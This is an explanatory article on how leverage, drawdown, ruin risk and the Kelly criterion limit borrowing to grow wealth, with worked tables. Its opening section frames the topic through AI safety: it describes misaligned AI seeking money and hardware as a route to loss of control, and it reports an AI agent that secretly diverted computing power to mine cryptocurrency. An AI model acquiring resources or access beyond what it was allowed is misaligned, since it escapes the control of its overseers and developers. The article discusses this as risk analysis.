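# Leverage, ruin risk and the Kelly criterion as limits on borrowing to accelerate growth

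## What borrowing does to gains, losses and growth

Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold more of an asset than one's own funds would buy. It multiplies both gains and losses. Homeowners, companies, banks and traders all rely on it, and an AI system with access to financial accounts could use it too. Whether borrowing would help a system with little money reach a much larger sum far sooner, or would probably bankrupt it first, depends largely on arithmetic that applies to any borrower. Debt speeds the growth of wealth up to a point, which can be calculated with a formula from the 1950s called the Kelly criterion. Beyond that point, more debt slows growth and makes collapse likely.

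Safety researchers care about the speed of growth because money can buy the means of making more money. They worry mainly about misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of its developers or users. Such a system might well seek money because, as *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues, money makes nearly any final goal easier to reach. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which assumes hostile AI, sketches a loop in which AIs earn money, partly by trading, and spend it on hardware that runs more AIs. A slow loop would give people years to notice and respond, but Karnofsky finds the speed hard to estimate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the ability to autonomously earn or seize money and computing power as relevant to loss of control. The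 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The usefulness of money doesn't show that an AI will pursue it, since, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes, a person can have many uses for money and still forgo it out of regard for other people, fairness and the law. But in at least one reported case, mentioned by Krueger (2026) in *Rogue AI is already here*, a Chinese AI agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

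### A small balance sheet

Suppose a trader has $100, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares.

| Assets | | Debt and equity | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $300 | Debt, owed to the lender | $200 |
| | | Equity, the trader's own | $100 |

Equity is the borrower's assets minus debts, which is $100 here. Leverage, written L, is the total position divided by equity. The trader has L = 3, so two-thirds of the position is borrowed. CORE Econ's *Unit 6 The financial sector*, a chapter of an economics textbook, instead defines leverage as debt divided by assets, which would make this trader's leverage 67%.

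Suppose the shares return 10% a year on average and the loan costs 5% a year. The trader's edge, the expected return minus the loan's interest rate, is then 5 percentage points. Volatility (σ) is the standard deviation of yearly returns, which measures how widely they scatter around the average. If σ is 10% and returns follow a bell curve, the return will be between 0% and 20% in about two years out of three.

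The Sharpe ratio (S) is the expected return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility. With a risk-free rate of 5%, the shares have S = (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5, close to that of the US stock market between 1976 and 2017. Borrowing at the risk-free rate does not change S. At L = 3, the expected return above that rate triples to 15% and volatility triples to 30%, so S is still 0.5. Most borrowers pay more than the risk-free rate, which slightly lowers their ratio.

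### A 10% move at different levels of leverage

The next table starts each trader with $100 of equity and ignores interest.

| Leverage | Position | Debt | Equity after a 10% rise | Equity after a 10% fall | Fall that removes all equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | $100 | $0 | $110 | $90 | 100% |
| L = 3 | $300 | $200 | $130 | $70 | 33.3% |
| L = 10 | $1,000 | $900 | $200 | $0 | 10% |

The debt stays fixed while the value of the position moves, so the equity changes by the full amount of every gain or loss. At leverage L, a trader whose position falls by a fraction x loses x × L of the original equity, so a fall of 1/L reduces the equity to zero.

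Investors in triple-leveraged products have met this limit in practice. The fund company GraniteShares ran a small product that aimed to deliver three times the opposite of the return on shares in the chipmaker AMD, so a one-third rise in the shares was enough to wipe it out. In October 2025 the shares jumped by as much as 38%, and the company had to close the product, which had gathered about $3 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *AMD Product's Total Wipeout Offers Warning as Firms Seek 3x ETFs* (2025). A product that triples the daily moves of Nvidia, another chipmaker, survived a smaller shock. It fell 51% on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia fell 17%, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek AI Crash*. Even after that day, its return over the previous two years was about 450% a year, which helps explain why people buy these products.

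A lender usually issues a margin call, a demand for more collateral, before the borrower's equity reaches zero. If the borrower doesn't provide the collateral, the lender sells the position.

### Return on equity

The same arithmetic covers a company that borrows to build a factory. The company earns its return on everything it owns, pays interest on the part it borrowed, and leaves the remainder to its owners. Dividing that remainder by the owners' equity gives

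**return on equity = return on assets + (return on assets − interest rate) × debt/equity**

The debt-to-equity ratio is always L − 1, which is 2 for the trader above, so the trader's expected return on equity is 10% + (10% − 5%) × 2 = 20%. The return on assets is the price change plus any dividends for a trader, and operating profit as a share of assets for a company.

CORE Econ gives the example of a firm with $100 million of equity that can borrow at 5%. The firm expects its assets to earn 10%, but they may earn nothing. In the table below, leverage is total assets divided by equity.

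| Debt ($ million) | Leverage | Return on equity if assets earn 10% | Return on equity if assets earn 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 50 | 1.5 | 12.5% | −2.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 15% | −5% |
| 300 | 4 | 25% | −15% |
| 900 | 10 | 55% | −45% |
| 1,900 | 20 | 105% | −95% |

In the right-hand column, the investment has lost nothing, and interest alone has consumed the owners' money. Borrowing reduces the owners' return whenever the assets earn less than the interest rate, even if the assets are still making a profit. If they earn 4%, the firm with $1,900 million of debt makes $80 million but owes $95 million in interest, so it loses 15% of its equity, while an owner with no debt would gain 4%.

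If the assets lost just 1%, the same firm would lose 115% of its equity and owe more than it owned. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they put in, and lenders bear the rest. CORE Econ presents both sides of the long dispute over this rule, with one side arguing that it encourages risky investments with high expected returns and the other that it tempts shareholders to take excessive risks because others bear part of the loss.

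Banks always operate with leverage near the bottom of the table. Net worth was about 5% of assets at Barclays in 2023, compared with a little over 45% at the carmaker Honda, so Barclays had leverage of roughly 20 and Honda of roughly 2. At L = 20, a 5% fall in the value of a bank's assets eliminates its entire net worth.

### Why average returns mislead

Everything so far concerns a single period. Someone who wants to turn a little money into a lot has to reinvest over many periods, and returns then compound instead of adding. Recovering from a 50% loss takes a 100% gain, and recovering from a 90% loss takes a 900% gain.

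Small swings do the same damage less visibly. If an asset rises 10% and then falls 10%, its average return is zero, but its holder ends up with 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original sum. A trader who resets leverage to 3 before each move ends up with 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, a loss nine times as large. With leverage of 10, the 10% fall wipes out the trader's entire stake.

Each period multiplies wealth by some factor, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so gains and losses in log wealth add up. Halving wealth changes its natural logarithm by −0.69 and doubling it by +0.69, so the two cancel. When the odds stay the same from round to round, the average change in log wealth converges to its expected value with probability one as the number of rounds grows. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) bases its argument on this result and points out that fluctuations lower long-run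 growth even when they leave the average return unchanged. In the standard model of a continuously fluctuating price, they lower it by σ²/2 a year.

The growth rate, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of wealth, therefore determines how long it takes to build a fortune. Turning $1,000 into $1 million adds 6.9 to the logarithm, which takes 69 years at a growth rate of 0.10 a year and about 35 years at 0.20.

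*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) uses a coin toss to show how much the average can differ from what a gambler experiences. Heads adds 50% to the gambler's wealth and tails takes away 40%. The average outcome of one toss is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a 5% gain, so anyone who looks only at averages will accept the bet every time. Over a long run, however, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The growth rate per toss is half the natural logarithm of 0.9, or −0.053, so wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss.

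After 100 tosses, a gambler who began with $100 and got 50 heads has 52 cents. Finishing ahead takes at least 56 heads, which happens about 14% of the time. Yet the average final amount over all possible sequences is around $13,000. More than half of that average comes from sequences with 71 or more heads, which make up fewer than two in 100,000. A very large crowd of gamblers who pooled their winnings could collect the average, but a single gambler almost certainly will not.

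The size of the bet matters as much as the odds. The table below compares different multiples of current wealth that the gambler could expose on every toss of the same coin, assuming any loan is interest-free.

| Position as a multiple of wealth | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Average return per toss | Long-run growth per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 1.125 | × 0.90 | +1.25% | +0.6% |
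| 0.5 | × 1.25 | × 0.80 | +2.5% | 0% |
| 1 | × 1.5 | × 0.60 | +5% | −5.1% |
| 2 | × 2.0 | × 0.20 | +10% | −36.8% |

A gambler who borrows to double the position doubles the average return but, in the long run, loses more than a third of the money per toss. A gambler who stakes only a quarter of the money on each toss of the same coin gets richer. The freedom to borrow does no harm in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more generally that adding options cannot lower the best expected result open to a system, provided that adding them takes nothing else away. The system may still use those options badly.

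People seem to understand some of this without the mathematics. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) compared gambles that added to or subtracted from wealth with gambles that multiplied it. Participants took fewer risks with the multiplicative gambles, and their caution was close to the level that maximises growth.

People disagree about how much the growth rate should guide decisions. Peters and Adamou treat it as the natural aim of anyone whose wealth compounds. They also argue that agents who maximise long-run growth end up with more resources than others and come to dominate their surroundings. But this result holds with near certainty only after enough rounds, and a borrower who has a deadline, or no use for a middling sum, may reasonably prefer a different gamble.

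### Drawdown and ruin

A drawdown is a fall in wealth from an earlier peak. If $100 grows to $200 and then drops to $80, the drawdown is 60%, and a gain of 150% is needed to return to the peak. Ruin means losing all equity, or so much of it that the borrower cannot continue. The Nvidia product had a drawdown of at least 51% but kept trading. The AMD product was ruined, so a later fall in AMD's shares could not recover its former holders' losses.

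A 60% drawdown reduces log wealth by 0.92, which later gains can recover, but losing everything reduces it to minus infinity. A strategy with any chance of losing everything in a single round therefore has a long-run growth rate of minus infinity, whatever its average return. Borrowing can create that chance. In the coin example, a gambler who never borrows can lose 40% on every toss and still have something left, while one who borrows to bet 2.5 times current wealth loses everything on the first tails.

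In practice, ruin comes well before capital reaches zero. A fund is ruined when its lenders close its positions, and a company when it cannot meet an interest payment. An AI that had to rent its own computing power would be ruined once its balance no longer covered the next bill.

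## How the Kelly criterion sets the growth-maximising leverage

The Kelly criterion came out of research on communication. In the 1950s John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, wanted to know what a noisy communication line is worth to the person receiving its messages. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already defined a line's rate of transmission in bits, but the meaning of that definition depended on a theorem about encoding messages, and many lines don't use coding. Kelly therefore considered a gambler, who could profit directly from better information.

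In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while other people are still taking bets. The teams are evenly matched, so a winning dollar earns a dollar. If the wire never errs, the gambler can stake everything and double the money each time. If it sometimes errs, staking everything still gives the highest average wealth, but the first error leaves the gambler broke. Kelly therefore assumed that the gambler stakes the same fraction of current wealth on every game, and calculated the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest. The resulting growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, equals Shannon's rate of transmission for the wire. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits per game, which lets the gambler double the money roughly every 34 games. A wire that is right half the time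 carries no information, so the gambler cannot profit from it.

### The stake for a simple bet

The same calculation works for any repeated bet with known odds, wherever the gambler's advantage comes from. The mathematician and fund manager Edward Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives the general version. Suppose each dollar staked earns b dollars of profit with probability p, and the gambler loses it with probability q = 1 − p. Someone who stakes a fraction f of current wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. The growth rate per bet, which is the expected change in log wealth, is

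**g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)**

Growth peaks where a slightly larger stake would add as much through wins as it costs through losses:

**pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f)**

The left side shrinks as f rises and the right side grows, so the two can meet only once. Multiplying out gives pb − pbf = q + qbf, and because p + q = 1, this simplifies to bf = bp − q. The best stake, written f*, is therefore

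**Kelly stake = (bp − q)/b**

The Kelly stake, as a fraction of wealth, is the edge (the expected profit per dollar staked) divided by the payout odds. An even-money bet on heads, with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, has an edge of 20 cents per dollar, as does a long shot that wins 30% of the time and pays 3 to 1. But the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth on the coin and under 7% on the long shot, because the long shot loses more often. At these stakes, wealth grows about three times as fast with the coin, at 2.0% a bet against 0.6%.

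The table shows what happens to a gambler who bets on heads with the 60/40 coin at different stakes. The last column assumes a typical run of 100 tosses, with 60 heads.

| Stake as a share of wealth | Average return per toss | Growth rate per toss | $100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2% | +1.50% | $450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | +4% | +2.01% | $749 |
| 30% | +6% | +1.47% | $437 |
| 40% | +8% | −0.24% | $78 |
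| 50% | +10% | −3.40% | $3 |

Growth reaches zero at a stake of about 39%, almost twice the Kelly stake. Above that, the gambler goes broke even though the coin favours them and the average return keeps rising with the stake. With a smaller edge, the zero point is even closer to twice the Kelly stake. In Thorp's example of a coin that wins 53% of the time, the best stake is 6%, growth falls to zero at a stake just under 12%, and doubling the money takes about 385 bets even at the best stake.

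Without an edge, the Kelly stake is zero. The slope of the growth curve at a zero stake equals the edge, bp − q, so if the edge is zero or negative, even the smallest bet lowers growth. A gambler who stakes 10% of wealth on every toss of a fair coin loses about 0.5% a toss in the long run, and would lose faster with a larger stake. Borrowing can only multiply an edge that already exists. Kelly found that in races with many runners, if at least one runner offers a favourable bet, backing some unfavourable ones too may raise growth by insuring against the favourable one losing. If no runner offers a favourable bet, the best stake is still zero.

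Many bets lose only part of the stake. If a losing bet takes a fraction *a* of the stake, Thorp's formula becomes (*bp* − *aq*)/(*ab*). For the coin discussed earlier, which adds 50% on heads and takes away 40% on tails, it gives (0.25 − 0.20)/0.20 = 0.25. The quarter position in the earlier table therefore maximises growth, and the half position, at which growth was zero, is twice Kelly.

When losses are small enough, the formula gives a stake larger than the gambler's wealth, which requires borrowing. *Kelly Criterion* (2020) discusses bets in which a gain and a loss are equally likely but the gain is five times as large. If the loss is 10% and the gain 50%, the best position is four times the gambler's wealth.

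### From bets to investments

The same logic applies to shares, whose prices move all the time and by any amount, not just by one fixed gain or loss. An investor with $1 of equity who holds L dollars of shares owes L − 1 dollars. Let μ be the expected yearly return on the shares, σ² the variance of that return, and r the risk-free interest rate, which for now is also the rate on the loan. The equity has an expected return of Lμ − (L − 1)r, or r + L(μ − r), and a variance of L²σ².

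To turn an average return into a growth rate, divide the year into very short steps. For a small return x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Over a short step the average of x² is almost the same as the variance, so growth is the average return minus half the variance:

**g(L) = r + L(μ − r) − L²σ²/2**

The term r is the return the equity would earn if held in cash. L(μ − r) is the edge multiplied by leverage. The last term is the growth lost to volatility, which rises with the square of leverage, so doubling L doubles the gain from the edge but quadruples this loss. In *A 4% withdrawal rate for retirement spending*, Thomas (2025) finds the same imbalance in a model of pensioners living off their savings, and concludes that leverage should have a limit even when loans are free.

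Keeping leverage constant requires selling shares after the price falls and buying after it rises, which loses money when the price reverses. For example, an investor with $100 of equity and $200 of shares has leverage of L = 2. If the price falls 10%, the investor has $180 of shares, $80 of equity and leverage of 2.25. To return to L = 2, the investor sells $20 of shares and repays part of the loan. If the price then returns to its starting level, the remaining $160 of shares rises to $177.78, which leaves $97.78 after subtracting the $80 debt, a loss of 2.2%. *Long Run Feedback in the Broker Call Money Market* (2019) calls this the whipsaw effect, and its cost rises with volatility.

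The slope of g(L) is (μ − r) − Lσ². Setting it to zero gives the leverage with the fastest growth, written L*:

**Kelly leverage = (μ − r)/σ²**

Since the Sharpe ratio S is (μ − r)/σ, L* is also S/σ. Putting it back into g(L) gives the highest growth rate available:

**peak growth = r + S²/2**

The maximum growth above the risk-free rate therefore depends only on the Sharpe ratio, and doubling the ratio quadruples that growth. Two investments with the same Sharpe ratio but different volatility have the same maximum growth, though the less volatile one needs more borrowing to reach it.

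The graph of g(L) is symmetrical about its peak at L*. It starts at the risk-free rate when L = 0, climbs steeply, flattens near the peak, and returns to the risk-free rate at 2L*. Beyond that, it falls ever more steeply. The right-hand columns of the table below apply the formula to the trader from the earlier balance sheet, whose shares returned 10% on average with 10% volatility while the loan cost 5%.

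| Leverage | Growth above the risk-free rate, as a share of the maximum | The trader's leverage | The trader's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 5.0% |
| Half of L* | 75% | 2.5 | 14.4% |
| L* | 100% | 5 | 17.5% |
| 1.5 times L* | 75% | 7.5 | 14.4% |
| Twice L* | 0% | 10 | 5.0% |
| 2.5 times L* | −125% | 12.5 | −10.6% |

At L = 10 the trader has an average return of 55% a year and volatility of 100%, yet the trader's money grows no faster than cash. Tripling leverage triples the average return above the interest rate. Brockwell (2021), in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment*, warns against the common mistake of assuming that it also triples long-run growth.

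Any growth rate available between L*, the growth-maximising leverage, and 2L* is also available below L* with less debt. Beyond 2L*, the investor would do better to hold cash. *Two Resolutions of the Margin Loan Pricing Puzzle* (2019) calls leverage above L* "insane" because it brings lower growth and more risk. This judgment assumes that the borrower cares only about growth and risk. Below L*, reducing leverage lowers both. Because growth falls only slightly just below L*, many investors use a fixed fraction of L*, an approach known as fractional Kelly.

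L* is very sensitive to volatility. If the trader's shares had a volatility of 20% instead of 10%, L* would fall from 5 to 1.25. Leverage of 3, which looked moderate at 10% volatility, would then be more than twice L*.

### A stock-index example

The trader's shares had unusually low volatility for their return. A more cautious assumption for a broad stock index is an expected return 5 percentage points above the risk-free rate and a volatility of 16%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.31. The Kelly leverage is then 0.05/0.16², or about 1.95, so an investor with $100 would borrow $95.

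| Leverage | Average return above the risk-free rate | Growth above the risk-free rate | Volatility of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 3.7% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | 4.6% | 24% |
| 1.95 (Kelly) | 9.8% | 4.9% | 31% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 3.5% | 48% |
| 3.9 | 19.5% | 0.0% | 62% |
| 5 | 25.0% | −7.0% | 80% |

Borrowing nearly doubles the size of the swings in the investor's wealth but raises growth by only 1.2 percentage points a year, from 3.7% to 4.9%. Past L = 2.9, wealth grows more slowly than it would with no debt. Leverage therefore adds little growth to an ordinary investment, even when the loan costs no more than the risk-free rate and the investor borrows the growth-maximising amount. A large improvement requires a much higher Sharpe ratio, which borrowing cannot provide.

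Researchers disagree about the best leverage for the stock market. Thomas finds that leverage above 1.6 would have been best historically for portfolios dominated by the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, though that model aims at retirement spending rather than pure growth. Peters and Adamou (2011), in *Leverage efficiency*, argue that the growth-maximising leverage for the whole market is drawn towards 1, so that borrowing to buy the market cannot beat it in the long run. They also argue that if the growth-maximising leverage strays far from 1, conditions become unstable and borrowing may feed a bubble. They find support in historical data. On the numbers above, choosing between L = 1 and L = 1.95 changes growth by about one percentage point a year, so the dispute matters more for a borrower's risk than for their growth.

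Short records of returns give unreliable estimates of the growth-maximising leverage. *Justifying the Volatility of S&P 500 Daily Returns* (2024) computed the best leverage over ten-week windows and found values from −88, a bet against the index of 88 times the investor's capital, to 162. The estimates varied less over longer periods.

Combining investments can greatly raise the growth-maximising leverage. Brockwell estimated after-tax returns for an S&P 500 fund and a fund of long-term US government bonds between 2001 and 2021, when the two tended to move in opposite directions. With an interest-free loan, the growth-maximising mix had total leverage of 6.67. The bonds offset some of the shares' swings, so the portfolio could carry more debt for the same volatility.

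### When the loan costs more than the risk-free rate

If the loan rate is r_b, the growth-maximising leverage is (μ − r_b)/σ², and an investor should borrow only if this is greater than 1. Garivaltis (2019), in *Nash Bargaining Over Margin Loans to Kelly Gamblers*, writes this condition as μ − σ² > r_b, which means that borrowing speeds up growth only if the investment's expected return exceeds the loan rate by more than its variance.

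Some investments are therefore worth buying with all of one's own money but not worth borrowing for. At a volatility of 16%, the variance is 2.56%. If the loan costs 2 points more than the risk-free rate, the best leverage is exactly 1 for every investment whose expected return exceeds the risk-free rate by between 2.56 and 4.56 points. The curve of growth against leverage has a kink at L = 1, because each dollar of shares beyond that point costs the loan rate instead of the interest the investor's own cash would have earned.

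The stock index in the example offers 5 points, so it falls just outside that range. The next table shows how much of the benefit of borrowing remains.

| Loan rate minus risk-free rate | Best leverage | Growth above the risk-free rate | Gain over not borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.95 | 4.88% | 1.16 points |
| 1 point | 1.56 | 4.13% | 0.41 points |
| 2 points | 1.17 | 3.76% | 0.04 points |
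| 2.44 points or more | 1 | 3.72% | none |

An extra borrowing cost of 2 percentage points removes almost all the growth gained from leverage. Thorp's S&P 500 example shows the same effect. He assumed an expected return of 11%, a volatility of 15% and a risk-free rate of 6%. If investors can borrow at 6%, the Kelly leverage is 2.22 and the growth rate is about 11.6%, compared with 9.9% without debt. If the loan costs 8%, the best leverage falls to 1.33 and the growth rate to 10.0%.

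Small borrowers tend to pay higher interest rates, which lowers their Kelly leverage. Garivaltis reports that in March 2019 Interactive Brokers charged 3.9% a year on loans of up to $100,000 and 2.7% to clients who borrowed more than $3 million. Under his assumptions about the S&P 500, which are more generous than those above, the lower rate alone raised the Kelly leverage from 2.8 to 3.3.

A lender with little competition can also raise its interest rate until it takes most of the gain from borrowing. In one of Garivaltis's examples, an index grows at 9% a year and the lender pays 3% for its own funds. An investor who could borrow at 3% would achieve a growth rate of 14.3%. The lender maximises its profit by charging 5.44%, which reduces the investor's growth rate to 10.3%.

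### What Breiman proved

Kelly had compared his gambler only with others who stake a fixed fraction every time. In 1961 Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the comparison to every possible strategy, including those that change the stake after wins and losses. He found that the Kelly strategy was the best both for being as rich as possible after many bets and for reaching a large target sum in as few bets as possible.

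Breiman proved that no strategy can grow a gambler's wealth to an infinite multiple of the Kelly gambler's. If another gambler's bets never become close to Kelly's, then with probability one the Kelly gambler's wealth eventually exceeds the other's by any given multiple.

On speed, he proved that the Kelly strategy reaches a sufficiently distant target sum in fewer bets, on average, than any substantially different strategy. Another strategy may reach a nearby target sooner, but the average number of bets it saves never exceeds a limit that is the same for all strategies and targets. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025) link the two results in *Optimal Betting*. The time needed to reach a distant target is close to the logarithm of the ratio of the target to starting wealth, divided by the growth rate, so the strategy with the fastest growth also reaches the target soonest.

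The proofs assume that the gambler repeatedly faces the same favourable bet, with independent outcomes and known odds, and that money is infinitely divisible. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* later extended the results from bets with a short list of outcomes to almost any random return with an average. The results also depend on reinvesting winnings. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to bet his winnings. His gains add up instead of compounding, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return.

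The theorems also concern the long run, and the Kelly stake's advantage can take many bets to appear. Thorp compared stakes of 1%, 2% and 3% on a coin that wins 51% of the time, where 2% is the Kelly stake. After 10,000 tosses, the Kelly gambler has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of the gambler who stakes 1%, and the same chance of being ahead of the one who stakes 3%. It takes 160,000 tosses to raise each chance to 98%. An active trader who makes many small independent bets might place that many in a lifetime, but someone who makes a few large bets a year will not.

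Breiman found that a different strategy is best for a gambler who has a fixed number of tosses and wants the highest chance of reaching a given sum. The best stakes depend on how much money the gambler has and how many tosses remain, but not on the size of the coin's bias, provided it favours the gambler. With many tosses, the Kelly strategy comes arbitrarily close to the best chance. Breiman could not find the strategy that reaches a fixed, nearby sum in the fewest tosses on average. He guessed that it follows Kelly until one bet could reach the target, then stakes just enough to reach it. No theorem can show that a person ought to want the fastest growth, as the economist Paul Samuelson argued against Kelly's followers.

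The formula for L* also assumes that prices move smoothly and that investors adjust their positions continuously, so equity can shrink but never reach zero. This assumption matters more for leveraged investors than any of the others. Brockwell notes that continuous adjustment is impossible in practice. Hakobyan and Lototsky exclude leverage from their basic model so that they can reasonably ignore margin calls and borrowing costs.

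Thorp shows that the formula can give far too much leverage when prices jump. For shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, he assumed an expected return of 20%, a volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 6%, which gave a Kelly leverage of 6.22. He advised against using that much because American share prices had fallen by more than 20% in a single day in October 1987. At that leverage, a 20% fall would wipe out the investor's equity and leave a debt equal to 24% of its original value. Thorp suggested leverage of 2 instead, the highest initial leverage that American rules then allowed an ordinary customer.

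The formula also assumes that the investor is too small to affect prices. *Long Run Feedback in the Broker Call Money Market* follows the mathematics to the conclusion that Kelly investors must eventually own the entire stock market. Well before that, their buying would raise prices and reduce the edge on which their growth depends.

### From blackjack to markets

Thorp was the first to put Kelly's idea to practical use. Shannon showed him the paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1960, shortly after Thorp worked out how to gain an edge at blackjack by tracking the cards already dealt. He used card counting to identify favourable hands and Kelly's rule to decide how much to stake. For an even-money bet, the rule is to stake a fraction of wealth equal to the edge, so a player with a 50.5% chance of winning bets 1%.

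In a casino, a player has to keep making small bets while waiting for good hands, which lowers the Kelly stake. Thorp calculated the effect for a simplified game in which half the hands win 51% of the time and the other half 49%. If the player can skip the bad hands, the Kelly stake on the good ones is 2%. If the player must bet a third as much on the bad hands as on the good ones, it drops to 1.2%. An investor who has to hold some poor positions to keep access to good ones faces the same kind of reduction.

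Thorp later tried the rule on sports betting. In 1994 he put up $50,000 to test a system devised by a computer scientist, which made a profit of $123,000 in 101 days of betting. Thorp deliberately underestimated the edge when setting the stakes, because betting too much costs more than betting too little.

By then he had been using Kelly's rule in the securities markets for over two decades. From November 1969 he ran an investment partnership that mostly bought securities and sold closely related ones short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. When two such holdings move together, most of the risk cancels out and volatility is very low. Because L* divides by the variance, the growth-maximising position can then be enormous, and in the limiting case of a certain profit the formula sets no upper limit. In December 1983, when the telephone company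 AT&T was being broken up, the partnership bought $330 million of the old shares and sold short $332.5 million of the new shares that would replace them.

By May 1998 the partnership and its successors had grown by about 20% a year for more than 28 years, with a volatility of about 6%. Thorp estimated that he had made around 1.25 million separate bets, averaging $65,000 each. With so many bets, luck is an unlikely explanation, and his record comes closer than most investing careers to the long run that Breiman's theorems require. But the record cannot show how much of the growth came from Kelly's rule and how much from Thorp's ability to find an edge, without which the Kelly bet would have been zero.

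## How the chance of deep loss and ruin rises with leverage

If prices move without jumps and interest is ignored, an investor who uses the full Kelly leverage has a 50% chance of seeing their starting wealth halve at some point. Half the Kelly leverage cuts that chance to 12.5%, and twice the Kelly leverage makes halving certain.

These figures come from a formula that Thorp gives for someone who always uses a fixed multiple c of the Kelly leverage, so that c = 0.5 means half Kelly. For any c up to 2,

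**chance of ever falling to a fraction x of starting wealth = x^(2/c − 1)**

At a multiple c, log wealth grows by S²(c − c²/2) a year on average, with a variance of c²S². Let starting wealth be 1 and later wealth be W. Growth lowers the average of W^(−k) and volatility raises it. The two effects cancel when k = 2/c − 1, so the average stays at 1. If the investor stops on reaching x, which happens with probability P, W^(−k) ends at x^(−k). Otherwise wealth eventually grows without limit and W^(−k) shrinks to zero. The average is therefore P × x^(−k), which must equal 1, so P = x^k.

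| Multiple of Kelly (c) | Share of maximum excess growth | Chance of ever falling to a half | Chance of ever falling to a tenth | Chance of doubling before halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million | 99% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 31% | 2.2% | 76% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 46% | 56% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Half Kelly and 1.5 times Kelly produce the same growth, but the chance of ever losing 90% of the starting money is 0.1% at half Kelly and 46% at 1.5 times Kelly. The chances in the table are the same whatever the investment's edge or volatility. The Sharpe ratio affects only how soon the losses tend to come.

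Falls from a peak are more common than falls below starting wealth. Anyone who invests for long enough will suffer a 50% drawdown, whatever multiple of Kelly they use. For an investor with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the average wait for one is about 17.5 years at half Kelly, 2.5 years at full Kelly and six months at twice Kelly.

Interest improves these odds somewhat. With the same Sharpe ratio and a risk-free rate of 5%, the chance of ever falling to half of starting wealth drops from 50% to 38% at full Kelly, and from 100% to 93% at twice Kelly.

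Even a long series of favourable bets can end in a loss. For a coin that wins 51% of the time, Thorp calculates that a gambler who stakes the Kelly amount of 2% still has a 16% chance of being behind after 10,000 tosses. The chance is 7% with a stake of 1% and 31% with a stake of 3%.

### What caution costs

Half Kelly has half the volatility of full Kelly and three quarters of its excess growth (growth above the risk-free rate). With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a risk-free rate of zero, wealth grows by 9.4% a year instead of 12.5%, so multiplying it a thousandfold takes about 74 years instead of 55.

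In exchange, the cautious investor can be confident of a profit much sooner. Thorp's formulas imply that an investor whose wealth grows by 10% a year at full Kelly, again ignoring interest, must wait 80 years to have a 98% chance of being ahead. At half Kelly, the same investor's growth drops to 7.5% a year, but the wait falls to about 36 years.

Most practitioners accept this trade-off. Thorp reports that, in his experience and that of many blackjack players and teams, most people strongly prefer half Kelly or something close to it. Bill Benter, a large-scale professional gambler, also used fractional Kelly. According to *KellyBench* (2026), he did so to make his results less sensitive to errors in his estimates, and he limited his bets because large ones moved the market against him.

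Some theorists derive the fraction of Kelly leverage to use from a dislike of uncertainty. In *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach*, Markov (2025) subtracts a penalty of λ/2 times the variance of log wealth from expected log wealth. The best leverage is then the Kelly leverage divided by 1 + λ, so λ = 1 gives half Kelly. Hakobyan and Lototsky apply a similar penalty to bets on a coin that wins 75% of the time. It lowers the stake from 50% of wealth to 20%, which reduces growth by 38% and variance by 86%. The right size for the penalty depends on how much risk a person will tolerate, which neither model can determine.

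### When the edge is smaller than it looks

Even a borrower who cares only about growth has a reason to stay below Kelly leverage, because their estimate of the edge may be wrong. Kelly leverage is proportional to the edge, so if the true edge is half the estimate, a borrower who believes they are at full Kelly is at twice Kelly, and their excess growth is zero.

The next table follows a comparison by Thorp. It shows excess growth as a percentage of the maximum that the investor expected.

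| Leverage chosen | True edge is half the estimate | Estimate is correct | True edge is 1.5 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimated Kelly | 25% | 75% | 125% |
| The estimated Kelly | 0% | 100% | 200% |
| 1.5 times the estimated Kelly | −75% | 75% | 225% |

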